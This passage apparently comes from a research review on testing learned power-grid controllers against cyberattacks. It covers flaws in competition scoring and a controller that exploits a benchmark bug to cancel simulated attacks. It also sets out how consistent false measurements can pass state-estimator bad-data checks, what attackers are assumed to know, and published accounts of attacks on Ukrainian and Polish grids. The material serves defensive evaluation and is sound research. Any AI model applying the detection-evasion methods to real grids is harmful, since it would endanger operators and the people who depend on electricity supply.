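*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2022 competition, whose network has 91 loads, so an average load is about 1% of demand. If one is disconnected, the episode ends, while a real operator would have a local outage to repair and would still be supplying the other 99% of demand. Operators also expect to lose a generator now and then, and keep reserves for it. A network that splits may keep running as separate islands, as it did in Huang and colleagues' simulations.

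Stopping the run at the first lost load can also hide a larger failure, because the run can't show whether the failure would have spread to the other 90 loads. The result is "game over" whether the grid would have lost 1% of demand or all of it.

Some episodes end because the controller gives an instruction that the simulator cannot carry out. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) tested an existing optimisation program on 764 simulated weeks, and the program failed in 694. In 485 of those failures, the simulator could not find generator outputs within the generators' limits that balanced supply and demand. On a real grid, such an instruction would more likely be rejected or partly followed than cause an immediate blackout, so counting all 694 failures as blackouts would badly exaggerate the physical damage.

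### How the competitions score an early end

The L2RPN competitions calculate a cost for each run and convert it into a score. If a run ends early, the 2020 scoring code in Grid2Op adds the cost of all demand on the network for every remaining step, at the price of the most expensive generator. Losing one load ends the run, so it counts as a blackout of the whole grid until the end of the scenario.

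The published code also seems to mix units. It converts megawatts to megawatt-hours when calculating operating costs, but adds up lost demand in megawatts at every step. With five-minute steps, a blackout therefore counts 12 times as much, relative to operating costs, as it would if lost demand were also converted to megawatt-hours.

The code then places the cost on a scale with four fixed points:

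| Score | Cost that earns it |
|---|---|
| −100 | Supplying no power for the whole scenario |
| 0 | Doing nothing |
| 80 | Only reconnecting lines, on a copy of the grid where overloads never disconnect a line |
| 100 | Cutting operating costs by about another 20% |

The zero point depends on how long the grid would have lasted without any control, so the same physical outcome can get very different scores. Suppose demand is constant over a week of 2,016 steps, and ignore operating costs. A controller keeps the grid running for 1,512 steps and leaves 504 unsupplied. If the grid would have lasted 500 steps without control, leaving 1,516 unsupplied, the score is 80 × (1,516 − 504) / 1,516 ≈ 53. The score is about 15 if the grid would have lasted 1,400 steps, and −16 if it would have lasted 1,800.

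A controller can complete a scenario and still score below zero if doing nothing would also have completed it and the controller spent more, for example on changing generator output. A very low score can also have a cause unrelated to the grid. In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, a controller received −100 if its program ran for more than 30 minutes on the evaluation platform.

Scores from different years aren't comparable either. Operating cost made up 70% of the score in Grid2Op's 2021 code and 60% in Grid2Op (2023), which added terms for the controller's confidence and its use of renewable energy. In the 2026 competition, operating cost made up 80%.

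### A controller that stops the attacks from happening

Krame Kadurha and colleagues built their own controller for that 2026 competition, on a 118-bus network with 186 lines. At each step, the controller lists possible actions, such as rearranging a substation, opening a line or changing generator output. It simulates each action ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The opponent divides the network into three regions and can attack 22 lines across them. In each region, it schedules attacks about 32 hours apart on average. The most heavily loaded line is four times as likely to be the target as the least loaded.

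The benchmark cancels an attack on a region if any attackable line there is already out of service. The controller exploits this by keeping one chosen line per region disconnected whenever the grid isn't too heavily loaded.

The rule may be a programming mistake. In Grid2Op's published code for this type of opponent, a comment describes cancelling an attack if *all* the attackable lines are disconnected, but the code cancels it if *any* of them is. The next part of the code chooses a target from the lines still in service, which would hardly be necessary if all of them were always in service. A cancelled attack also leaves the countdown at zero, so the opponent uses up another scheduled attack at every step. If one line is disconnected when an attack is due, a region can therefore lose its attacks for the rest of the week in less than an hour.

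Krame Kadurha and colleagues measured the effect by running the controller on the same 764 scenarios with and without opening the chosen lines.

| Controller | Attacks that took place | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 62 | 706 |
| Without opening the chosen lines | 2,378 | 679 |
| Doing nothing | 1,226 | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 3,513 | 92 |

Without the open lines, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 38, from 62 to 2,378, but completions fell only from 92% to 89%. This suggests that the rest of the controller could already handle most of these attacks. The authors warn that the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack. The counts alone could mislead someone into thinking that the open lines made the controller almost immune.

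Opening the lines helped somewhat. The controller completed 60 scenarios only when it opened the lines and 33 only when it did not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Those 33 scenarios suggest that opening the lines can also do harm. The controller opens them without first simulating whether this is safe.

The second row doesn't show performance against the full schedule of attacks either. In that test, the controller still avoided reconnecting a line if it was the only attackable line out of service in its region, so the first attack could protect the region from later ones. This fits the total of 2,378 attacks, which is about one per region in each scenario (three regions times 764 scenarios is 2,292), whereas the schedule nominally allows about five per region in a week.

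Under this rule, reconnecting a line, which is normally good for a grid, also opens the region to attack again. The controller in the last row of the table, which only reconnected lines, faced nearly three times as many attacks as one that did nothing, and it completed fewer scenarios.

If a line were already out of service, a real attacker would still attack, and might even prefer it that way. Suppose three parallel lines share 180 MW equally and each can carry 100 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and stay within their limits. If the controller has already disconnected one and an attacker disconnects another, the last line has to carry 180 MW. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can choose another target could exploit this lost redundancy. They chose lines whose removal causes relatively little loading elsewhere, which reduces the danger but doesn't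 remove it.

They propose testing against attackers that adapt their timing and targets. A simpler first test would be to change the cancellation rule so that the opponent attacks one of the remaining lines, then rerun the same scenarios.

In the competition's final test, the controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios and scored 64.39. In the earlier validation phase, it completed 184 of 208 but scored 72.93. The authors have not found the cause. Different failure times could explain the gap. If the 2026 scoring kept the 2020 rules for scenarios that a controller could survive by doing nothing, a larger number of those scenarios in the final test could also explain it.

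These results are also not evidence for learned control. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components in earlier versions of their controller. One that proposed extra actions brought no detectable improvement, and the best one for ranking actions only matched their hand-written formula. A policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. They point out that these findings apply only to the models they tested. Their controller could still be useful in attack studies as the strong conventional option in the four-way comparison.

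### Rewards and survival times can hide physical harm

A training reward can even improve when the grid gets worse. A teaching notebook from Grid2Op (2020) rewards spare capacity on each line with

m = max(0, 1 − i/M)²

where i is the current and M is the line's limit. A line at 70% of its limit earns 0.09, but a disconnected line carries no current and earns the maximum of 1. An attack that disconnects a lightly used line could therefore raise the total reward at first. The notebook points out that disconnecting everything would be the best strategy if the game-over rules didn't prevent it. The formula also gives zero to any overloaded line, whether it is at 101% or 190%. Marchesini and colleagues avoid the first problem by penalising disconnected lines.

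The operating cost in the Grid2Op competition code includes energy losses, changes to generator output, curtailed renewable energy and storage use, but has no term for overloads, voltage violations or switching. If false readings made a controller overload a line for ten minutes and switch equipment hundreds of times, the score might barely change as long as the grid kept running.

Counting violations is better but can still mislead. In Chung and Zhang's experiment, the violation count and the reward ranked the two attacks differently. One safety measure in Marchesini and colleagues' benchmark counts overloaded and disconnected lines at each step, regardless of how large the overloads are.

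An attack study should instead report quantities that a grid operator would recognise. The most important is unserved energy, the electricity that customers wanted and did not get:

E = Σₜ Uₜ Δt

Here Uₜ is the demand left unsupplied at step t, in megawatts, and Δt is the length of a step in hours. For limits on current or voltage, one can report the peak, the total time outside the limit, and the two combined:

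S = Σₜ max(0, xₜ − L) Δt

where xₜ is the measured value and L is the upper limit. For low voltage the subtraction is the other way round. Researchers should also count how often lines, breakers, tap changers and capacitors operated, and compare this with a normal week.

The table applies this to three invented cases, each covering a week on a grid with a constant demand of 1,000 MW. In cases A and B, the episode ends after six days. In A, one 10 MW load loses power for two hours. In B, the whole grid collapses and operators restore it at a steady rate over 12 hours, so on average half the demand is unmet during that time.

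| Illustrative result | A: one load lost | B: whole grid collapses | C: week completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 1,728 of 2,016 | 1,728 of 2,016 | 2,016 of 2,016 |
| Demand charged under the 2020 rules | All demand for 24 hours | All demand for 24 hours | None |
| Unserved energy | 10 × 2 = 20 MWh | 500 × 12 = 6,000 MWh | 0 |
| Overloads | None | Two lines at 160% for 10 minutes | One line at 110% for 10 minutes, then at 130% for 10 minutes |
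| Overload size × time, in percentage-point hours | 0 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Switching operations (normally 40) | 40 | 45 | 400 |

A and B have the same survival time and the same blackout charge in the competition, although B leaves 300 times as much demand unserved. C has a perfect survival time, but the attack caused an overload and ten times the normal amount of switching.

Unserved energy is harder to calculate than survival time because Grid2Op stops before anyone restores the supply. Researchers could record how much demand was disconnected when the episode ended and continue the event in another simulator. If they can't, they should at least give results for several restoration times. In case A, a ten-hour repair would raise unserved energy from 20 to 100 MWh, still far below case B. Where the power flow has no solution, the simulation doesn't determine how much demand is lost, so reporting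 a range is better than assuming a total blackout.

### Few scenarios, one network and one kind of attack

The 2020 competition ranked controllers on 24 simulated weeks, two from each month. If a controller completed 22 of them, its true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. If it completed 189 of 208 scenarios, the range would narrow to about 86% to 94%. Both ranges are 95% intervals that treat the scenarios as independent random draws. The organisers selected the 24 weeks to represent different operating problems, so the first range may still be too narrow.

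Krame Kadurha and colleagues' work shows how a small sample can mislead. During validation, their controller used ten training scenarios to compare two sets of lines to keep open. The alternative set led by 16.5 points and passed a statistical test, so the controller adopted it. On the 208 validation scenarios, the score rose by only 0.78, which was within the noise. When the controller repeated the comparison in the final phase, the alternative trailed by 4.2 points.

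More scenarios would reduce this kind of error, but they would not make up for having only one network. A thousand more weeks on the same 118-bus network would improve the estimate only for that network, with its particular critical lines and spare capacity. To generalise to other grids, a study needs several networks that differ in these respects. It should report results for each one, since an average could hide a network on which the attack does nothing.

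What a test can show also depends on what it counts as an attack. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested one network and one attack protocol, and say that other networks and comparisons are needed to show whether their results transfer. In their final test, the controller completed about nine in ten weeks against an opponent that it could often prevent from attacking. This supports conclusions only about that network and weeks generated the same way. The test can't show how the controller would respond to false measurements, because the opponent only disconnects lines.

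## Follow the measurements from sensor to controller

Most simulated attacks on measurements change the numbers in the controller's input and leave out the path from the sensor to the controller. On a transmission grid, a reading passes through several devices and programs before a controller could use it, and one of those programs checks the readings against each other. Leaving out that check can make an attack look too easy, because a real control centre might have noticed that the false readings were inconsistent. It can also make an attack look too weak, because an attacker whose false readings agree with each other may be able to make much larger changes undetected than most experiments allow.

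### From the substation to the policy

A voltage reading on a transmission grid starts at an instrument in a substation. A remote terminal unit, a small computer in the same substation, collects it with other readings and sends them to the control centre, where a master computer gathers data from the whole grid. Engineers call this system SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. The state estimator combines the readings with a model of the network to calculate the most likely voltage at every bus. Other programs use the result, for instance to work out which equipment failures would be dangerous. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010), Teixeira, Dán and colleagues describe this path and note that many readings travel over unencrypted links.

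*Co-simulation for Cyber Security Analysis* (2017) identifies three places before the state estimator where an attacker could change a reading: the remote terminal unit, the communication network and the master computer. Most experiments on learned controllers instead change the data after the point where an estimator would have run. Chung and Zhang altered the policy's inputs directly, as did Tjhay and colleagues. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Voltage Control under Cyber-Induced Uncertainty* (2023) alters them using a probability distribution over the values the controller might observe in place of each true state.

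Where an attacker changes the data determines which limits on the attack make sense. Someone who could change data between the estimator and the controller would already be past the consistency check, so they would have no need to keep the changes small to avoid failing it. Someone who changes readings at a substation has to get past the check. They also can't choose the controller's inputs one by one, because each estimate depends on many readings. An experiment that alters every input separately but caps each change at 5% or 10% doesn't match either attacker very well.

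Some controllers work without a state estimator. Central frequency control usually reads frequency and flows to neighbouring areas directly, because it needs new values every few seconds and estimators tend to run every few minutes. Adding noise straight to those readings, as Dini and colleagues did, is therefore a more realistic shortcut than it would be for congestion control.

### The measurement model and the residual

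State estimation starts from the measurement model

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of readings and x is the state, the size and phase angle of the voltage at every bus. The function h uses the power flow equations to calculate what each meter should show in that state, and e contains the meters' ordinary errors. A network with N buses has 2N − 1 unknowns, because the angle at one bus is fixed as the reference.

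The estimator needs more readings than unknowns so that it can check the readings against each other. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) uses 68 readings for the 27 unknowns of the 14-bus network and 591 for the 235 unknowns of the 118-bus network.

The estimator chooses the state that fits the readings best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It minimises

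J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's error. If x̂ is the state it chooses, the residual of meter i is

rᵢ = zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂)

which is the difference between the actual reading and the one that the estimated state implies.

Bad data detection looks for residuals that are too large. One common test adds them all up by comparing J(x̂) with a threshold. Another, the largest normalized residual test, looks at each meter separately and calculates

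rᵢᴺ = |rᵢ| / √Ωᵢᵢ

where Ωᵢᵢ is the variance that ordinary meter errors would give that residual. If the largest of these values is above a threshold, usually 3, the estimator treats that reading as bad, discards it and calculates the state again.

### Three voltage meters on one bus

Suppose three meters measure the voltage at the same bus, each with an error standard deviation of 0.005 p.u. The true voltage is 1.00 p.u., and to keep the arithmetic simple, the only error in the readings is the false data. Since the meters are equally accurate, the estimate is the average of their readings.

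An attacker adds 0.1 p.u. to one reading. The average rises to 1.033, so the false reading of 1.10 has a residual of 0.067. With ordinary errors, that residual would have a standard deviation of 0.005 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.0041, so the normalized residual is 0.067 / 0.0041 ≈ 16. Because this is far above 3, the estimator discards the reading, and the estimate returns to 1.00.

If the attacker adds 0.1 p.u. to all three readings, the average is 1.10 and every residual is zero, so the test doesn't detect the attack even though the estimate is wrong by 0.1 p.u.

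Falsifying two of the three readings makes the correct one the outlier. Its normalized residual is about 16, so the estimator discards it and keeps the two false readings.

| Meters on the bus | Meters falsified by 0.1 p.u. | Largest normalized residual | What the test does | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16 | Discards the false reading | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | Discards the true reading | 0.1 p.u. |
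| 3 | 3 | 0 | Nothing | 0.1 p.u. |
| 2 | 1 | 14, for both meters | Detects a problem but can't tell which meter is wrong | Depends on which it discards |
| 1 | 1 | None, because the residual is always 0 | Nothing | 0.1 p.u. |

The size of a false reading does matter when the attacker controls only one of the three meters. An error of about 0.018 p.u. in that meter's reading would put its normalized residual at the detection threshold but move the estimate by only 0.006 p.u., roughly the effect of one tap step on the regulators in Gao and Yu's networks. An attacker who stayed below the threshold would therefore gain very little.

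### False data that leave the residuals unchanged

The case in which all three meters agree is a simple example of a general result. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) proves it for the DC power flow model, which, despite its name, is a linear approximation of AC power flow that ignores reactive power and differences in voltage magnitude. In this model, h(x) becomes Hx, where the matrix H depends on how the lines connect and on their impedances.

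Suppose the attacker adds a list of false values a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c. Then the false values are exactly what the meters would show if the state had changed by c. The estimator responds by adding c to its estimate, and the residuals become

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residuals are the same as before the attack, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones will too. The proof holds for c of any size. In the example with three meters, H is a column of three ones and c is 0.1.

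An attacker may need to control only a few meters, if they are the right ones. In Liu, Ning and Reiter's simulations of the IEEE 300-bus network, which has 1,122 meters, 10 were enough in most cases to introduce a chosen error into one state variable. This is possible because the angle at one bus affects only the readings at that bus, at its neighbours and on the lines between them. Liu, Ning and Reiter also proved that an attack always exists if the attacker controls more meters than the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, whichever meters those are. On the 300-bus network, which has one unknown angle for nearly every bus, that guarantee requires controlling more than 800 meters.

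The paper openly states its assumptions. The attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes with maintenance and unexpected outages and is normally known only to the control centre. The attacker also has to change readings from meters that are often in protected substations. Experienced operators may notice a problem that the software doesn't detect. The proof also uses the DC model, which becomes inaccurate on large grids.

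A controller of the kind tested in Grid2Op would make the current configuration harder for an attacker to know, because each switching action changes the matrix H. Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* lists a topology processor, which tracks how the network is connected, among the control centre's programs. An attacker who didn't know the current connections could prepare false readings that were consistent before the controller's last action but inconsistent after it.

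### AC models and incomplete knowledge

Real estimators often use the full AC equations, so the exact proof no longer applies. *PowerFDNet* (2022) sets out what an attacker needs instead. The false values have to satisfy

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

which depends on the present state x̂ as well as on the network. The attacker now has to know the voltages around the target as well as the lines.

An attacker who uses the linear approximation anyway will leave a residual, but it may be very small. Suppose the flow on a line is 1,000 sin θ megawatts, where θ is the angle difference between its ends, and θ is 0.1 radians, so the line carries about 100 MW. To make θ appear 0.05 radians larger, the linear formula adds 49.8 MW to the flow reading, and the exact formula adds 49.6 MW. If the meter has a standard deviation of 1 MW, nobody would notice the 0.15 MW mismatch, even though the reading is wrong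 by half of the true flow. For a change of 0.3 radians, the formulas add 298.5 and 289.6 MW, and the 9 MW mismatch would be much easier to detect.

This fits what Teixeira and colleagues found when they tested linear attacks on state-of-the-art control-centre software, using a network of 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 branches. Somewhat to their surprise, the attacks went undetected in the cases they studied even when the false data were very large. They also found that the attacks become much harder if the utility adds meters or secures some of the existing ones. Attacks that make large changes can also fail because the estimator may not find a solution, which operators would presumably notice.

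An attacker who has no model of the grid might learn from past data instead. Liu, Wu and Liu tested three attacks that replace the readings with the output of a neural network trained on past readings. The usual test on J caught between 1% and 5% of these attacks on the 14- and 118-bus networks, about the same as its false alarm rate.

However, the false readings fit the power flow equations better than real ones do, because a neural network can learn the regular patterns in past readings but not the random errors of individual meters. On the 14-bus network, J was typically about 40 for real readings and between 2 and 10 for false ones. The usual test raises an alarm only for high values. When Liu, Wu and Liu also raised an alarm for unusually low values, they caught 89% to 99% of the attacks, with false alarms on about 4% of normal readings. Detection fell to between 70% and 88% when the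 meter errors were correlated or did not follow the usual bell curve. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who know about the new test and adapt to it.

The study found that an estimator can amplify an attack. For an attack on the 14-bus network, the average change in the estimator's output was larger than the average change in the readings in every case, typically by 38%. An experiment that applies a 5% change directly to the controller's inputs might therefore understate the effect of a consistent 5% change to the meters. The study doesn't include a controller, so it can't show whether the attack would have harmed the grid.

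### Where the 10% limit comes from

Tjhay and colleagues kept most of their false readings within 10% of the true value because, they say, state estimation can miss changes up to that size. They attribute this claim to *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021).

Zheng and colleagues tested learned controllers that rearrange the 14-bus and 118-bus networks, and designed input changes to make the controllers perform as badly as possible. They also proposed indices to identify the changes most likely to cause a malfunction, and found that performance could fall significantly. According to Chen and colleagues, the controller was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action on a fixed list, and the threat depends on the attacker making full use of the controller's weights. The study is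 evidence about how a controller responds to altered inputs, but Zheng and colleagues mention no test of a state estimator and no 10% bound in their abstract.

Even if 10% were the right limit for one set of meters on one of those networks, it wouldn't generalise to others. In the example with three voltage meters, a 10% change produces a normalized residual of 16 if it affects one meter and 0 if it affects all three. Percentages are also a poor measure of how visible a change is. If a flow meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 MW, a 10% change is ten standard deviations on a line carrying 100 MW and half a standard deviation on a line carrying 5 MW.

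The cap is probably too high for Tjhay and colleagues' gradient-based attack, which altered every reading separately. Suppose 100 MW flows into a substation on one line and leaves on two others, carrying 60 MW and 40 MW. If the first reading rises by 10% and the others fall by 10%, 110 MW seems to enter and only 90 MW to leave, a 20 MW mismatch that a state estimator could detect. But the cap may also be too low, because an attack that keeps the readings consistent with each other could hide a much larger change, as in Teixeira and colleagues' tests.

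This may not change that experiment's conclusion much, because the learned attacker caused most of the damage and the 10% limit didn't apply to its zeros and very large numbers.

Chen and colleagues similarly assume that their 5% changes are small enough to get past bad data detection, but they don't simulate a state estimator. In the voltage experiments, their attacker altered demand and renewable generation data. On a transmission grid, an estimator would compare those figures with the flows on nearby lines and might well detect a mismatch. If the attacker instead changed the reading from one of the three voltage meters described above by 0.05 p.u., that reading's normalized residual would be about 8.

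### Distribution feeders have fewer checks

False measurements are often much harder to detect on distribution feeders. Many feeders have only a few voltage meters at the substation and at regulators or capacitor banks, little else that reports in real time, and no state estimator. A reading that can't be checked against others has no residual, as in the last row of the table.

A utility that does estimate the state of a feeder usually has to fill the gaps with typical demand figures. Suppose one meter has a standard deviation of 0.005 p.u., and the only other information is a voltage calculated from typical demand, with a standard deviation of 0.03. An attacker changes the meter's reading from 1.04 to 0.96 p.u. The normalized residual is

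0.08 / √(0.005² + 0.03²) ≈ 2.6

which is below the threshold of 3. Because the meter is so much more accurate than the demand figures, the estimator trusts it and puts the voltage at about 0.96. A controller would then raise a voltage that was already high.

But with few meters, the attacker also has fewer readings to falsify. In PowerGym, an attacker like Chung and Zhang's can alter the voltage reading at every point of the feeder, but most real feeders don't have that much live data. A controller trained for a real feeder would have to work with a handful of readings or with estimates based on them. If it used estimates, one false reading would shift them for a whole stretch of line.

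Changing each voltage reading separately can also produce obviously implausible values, even without a formal test. Suppose two neighbouring points differ by 0.002 p.u., and an attacker raises one reading by 0.1 p.u. and lowers the other by the same amount. The readings now differ by about 0.2 p.u. The voltage drop along a line is roughly proportional to the current, so a real difference that large would require about a hundred times the actual current. A simple comparison between neighbours would catch such differences, but whether Chung and Zhang's attacks produced them depends on how they scaled the inputs.

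Some researchers use machine learning to estimate the state of distribution networks, which may add another weakness. Afrin and Ardakanian (2023) point out that false inputs resembling normal sensor data can reduce the accuracy of these estimators and, in turn, the performance of any controller that relies on them. The controller could be a conventional one that uses no machine learning.

### The harm that remains when false data must look normal

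Few studies combine a learned grid controller, false readings that have to pass a realistic check, and a measure of physical harm. *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) comes close. It applies physical constraints in assessing learned controllers for security-constrained optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator outputs so that the grid can survive equipment failures. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control* (Wan and colleagues, 2022) reports effective and stealthy attacks on the IEEE reliability test system. Its proposed defence corrects the controller's observations according to how far apart successive states are, so it relies on consistency over time.

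In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked a learned controller that charges and discharges a battery in a simulated house. The controller uses 31 inputs, including weather, electricity prices, solar output and the battery's charge. There is no state estimator between the sensors and the controller.

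The strongest attack was designed to make the controller take the worst possible action at every step. It more than tripled power consumption, but the changes to the inputs were obvious. An attack designed only to change the action almost always did so, but it had little effect on consumption because the new action was often close to the old one. A new method pushes the controller from charging to discharging or the reverse. It had more than twice the effect of the simpler attack, with similar changes to the inputs.

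When the attack made only carefully limited changes, a statistical test could not tell the false inputs from the real ones, and the attack still had a significant effect. But Broda-Milian and colleagues found that the false inputs changed differently from one step to the next, a difference that a detector examining each moment separately would have missed. The test is statistical, so it doesn't check whether, say, the solar output fits the sunshine reading. One house is far too small to affect the grid, so the harm is a higher electricity bill unless an attacker could do the same to very many buildings.

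Small errors can also add up. *Invisible Manipulation* (2024) uses reinforcement learning for the attacker instead of the controller. Starting well before the intended harm, the attacker generates false battery voltages and currents that are small enough in error to pass a residual test. The target is an extended Kalman filter, a conventional way to estimate a battery's charge. If the estimate came only from adding up the current, a reading that was wrong by 2 amperes for ten hours would put the charge of a 100 ampere-hour battery off by 20%. The filter also uses the voltage to correct its estimate, which is presumably why the attacker falsifies both. The attack worked on a real-time simulation of a microgrid, but because it deceived an estimator, it would threaten a conventional controller as much as a learned one.

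The most direct evidence about physical harm to transmission grids comes from studies of conventional dispatch software. Earlier work had found that consistent false data could make such software overload a line. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this result depended on using software that didn't plan for outages. The same attacks caused no overloads when the software kept the grid N-1 secure, meaning able to withstand the loss of any one component. Attacks designed for this more realistic software could do physical harm, but only if the attacker controlled a large share of the measurements and also physically caused an outage.

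A year earlier, the same researchers found in *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) that cleverly designed false data could cause "post-contingency overflows" on the synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid. This result looks more worrying, but the two papers are compatible because these overloads appear only after something else fails.

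For example, suppose a line can carry 100 MW and would pick up another 30 MW if its neighbour failed. Secure dispatch keeps it at or below 70 MW, which leaves a 30 MW safety margin. If false data hide 15 MW, a line that appears to carry 70 MW really carries 85 MW. That is still within its limit, but half the safety margin is gone, and the line would be overloaded at 115 MW if the neighbour failed.

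A learned controller might not leave that margin. If its reward counts only current overloads, it may run the line at 95 MW, and then the same hidden 15 MW would overload the line even without an outage. Lehna and colleagues added a rule to their controller that checks whether the grid could withstand losing a line. This rule would help, but it would have to use the same false data, so it might allow an action that leaves the real grid without enough margin.

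## Check what the attacker is assumed to know and control

An attacker who can get false readings past a utility's checks still has to work out which ones would mislead the controller. Most experiments remove this problem by giving the attacker the policy's weights, a copy of the simulator or unlimited queries to the controller. Some of these assumptions only make the damage estimate more cautious, but others are necessary for the attack to work.

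### What simulated attackers know and can do

Chung and Zhang gave their attacker complete knowledge of the policy. In every simulated hour, the attacker reads the true voltages along the feeder, calculates the most harmful change and substitutes the false values before the controller acts. It leaves the controller's other inputs alone, such as the battery charge and the device positions. Chung and Zhang argue that earlier studies relied too much on random or uninformed attackers, and that an informed one can do far more harm. Their argument is reasonable, but their threat model only limits how far each reading may change and doesn't cover how anyone would get the policy's weights.

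Tjhay and colleagues describe their gradient attack as black-box. The attacker nudges each input up and down and observes how the policy's output changes. This takes two queries per input and is repeated several times at every step. With 50 inputs and ten rounds, that would be 1,000 queries per five-minute step, or about 8 million over a four-week episode. The attacker also needs to know the value that the policy assigns to its top-ranked action, which the operator of a controller in service would have little reason to reveal.

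A live controller might also act on the readings an attacker sent as queries. In practice, the attacker would need a private copy to experiment on, and someone with a private copy could probably extract its weights. This kind of black-box attack is therefore closer to a white-box one than its name suggests. Chen and colleagues similarly assume that an attacker can't get into the model itself, because operators keep it secure, but can query it and observe public data about the grid. They consider this realistic, but a utility that protects its controller that well would probably not let outsiders query it.

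Attackers that use reinforcement learning need an environment to train in. *PHANTOM* (2025), a study of attacks on electric vehicle charging, trains two attacking policies on a neural network that imitates the grid. One chooses which charging sites to attack and for how long, and the other falsifies readings of battery charge, voltage, demand and frequency. Such an attacker could train without the utility's own simulator, but would need enough data to build a substitute and access to several kinds of measurement.

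In their study of a home battery, Broda-Milian and colleagues describe one of the least demanding attacks. The attacker records the controller's past inputs and actions, trains a neural network to imitate the controller, and uses that network to design false inputs. The attack significantly increased power consumption, but it required larger changes to the inputs than an attack using the controller's real weights. Anyone who could read the controller's data could collect such a record.

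Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that a model's users can generally either query it and see its outputs or have no access to it. They concluded that research often assumes that attackers can make more queries than is practical, although all six types of attack they considered are relevant in practice. The survey covers AI in general, but a controller inside a utility's control centre probably belongs in the no-access group.

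### Which assumptions give a worst-case bound

One way to sort the assumptions is to ask what would happen if each were false. An attacker who doesn't have the policy's weights may still find harmful readings by using an imitation of the policy, but knowledge of the policy wouldn't help an attacker who can't change what the controller receives.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains how to interpret a test with full knowledge. Attackers who know less should do no better than a strong attacker who knows everything, so the test gives a cautious estimate of how a model would hold up against them. But it can miss the true worst case, because the search for harmful inputs may not find the best ones. If H* is the most harm that anyone could do with a given degree of control over the data, then

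H_full ≤ H* and H_partial ≤ H*

where H_full and H_partial are the harm from two actual attacks, one with full knowledge of the policy and one with partial knowledge. Nothing guarantees that H_full is the larger of the two. Chung and Zhang's two attacks had the same knowledge and the same cap on changes, but one caused nearly twice as many voltage violations as the other. By that measure, at least one of them was well short of the maximum.

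| Assumption | Where it appears | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Chung and Zhang | An imitation may do, but with larger changes to the data |
| Copy of the simulator | *PHANTOM* uses a learned substitute | A learned attacker has nowhere to practise |
| Repeated queries | Tjhay and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | The attacker needs the weights or a record of past behaviour |
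| Control of many readings | Chung and Zhang | The attack may do little or fail completely |
| New calculation at every step | Chung and Zhang, Tjhay and colleagues | The attacker has to prepare false data in advance, which may not suit the grid's condition |

The first three assumptions concern knowledge, and an attacker can partly replace one kind of knowledge with another. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that their line attacks transferred between controllers, and concluded that hiding the code or the training method would not be a sufficient defence.

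The last two assumptions matter more. To calculate new false data at every step, the attacker has to intercept the true readings, work out the changes and pass on the false values before the controller acts. An hour between steps is plenty of time for this, but a frequency controller that acts every few seconds leaves much less. Altering a hundred readings is as easy as altering one in a simulator, but on a real grid the attacker would have to break into many sites or into a place where their readings are collected.

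Broda-Milian and colleagues call the white-box attack a "risk ceiling", but it is a ceiling only for attackers with the same control over the data. Chung and Zhang's attacker has to keep every change under the cap. An intruder who controls a substation's communications might be able to send any value, and one who reached the control system might not need to falsify anything.

### What intruders have done to real grids

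Investigators have published fairly detailed accounts of attacks in Ukraine and Poland. *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial systems, covers the 2015 attack. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023), by Proska, Wolfram and colleagues at the security firm Mandiant, describes the 2022 attack, which Mandiant investigated, and compares it with those of 2015 and 2016. For Poland, the main sources are the *Energy Sector Incident Report* and the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, both by CERT Polska, the country's national cybersecurity response team.

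| Attack | What the attackers reached | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three distribution companies | Breakers opened at more than 50 substations, and customers lost power |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Industrial control equipment | A blackout |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | The control system for one organisation's substations | An unplanned outage, probably from commands to open breakers |
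| Poland, December 2025: at least 30 wind and solar farms | Equipment where the farms connect to the grid | Operators lost communication and remote control, but generation continued |
| Poland, same day: large heat and power plant | The company's computer network | Security software blocked the program meant to destroy its data |
| Poland, same day: smaller heat and power plant | Industrial controllers | A steam turbine stopped, but no customer lost heat or electricity |

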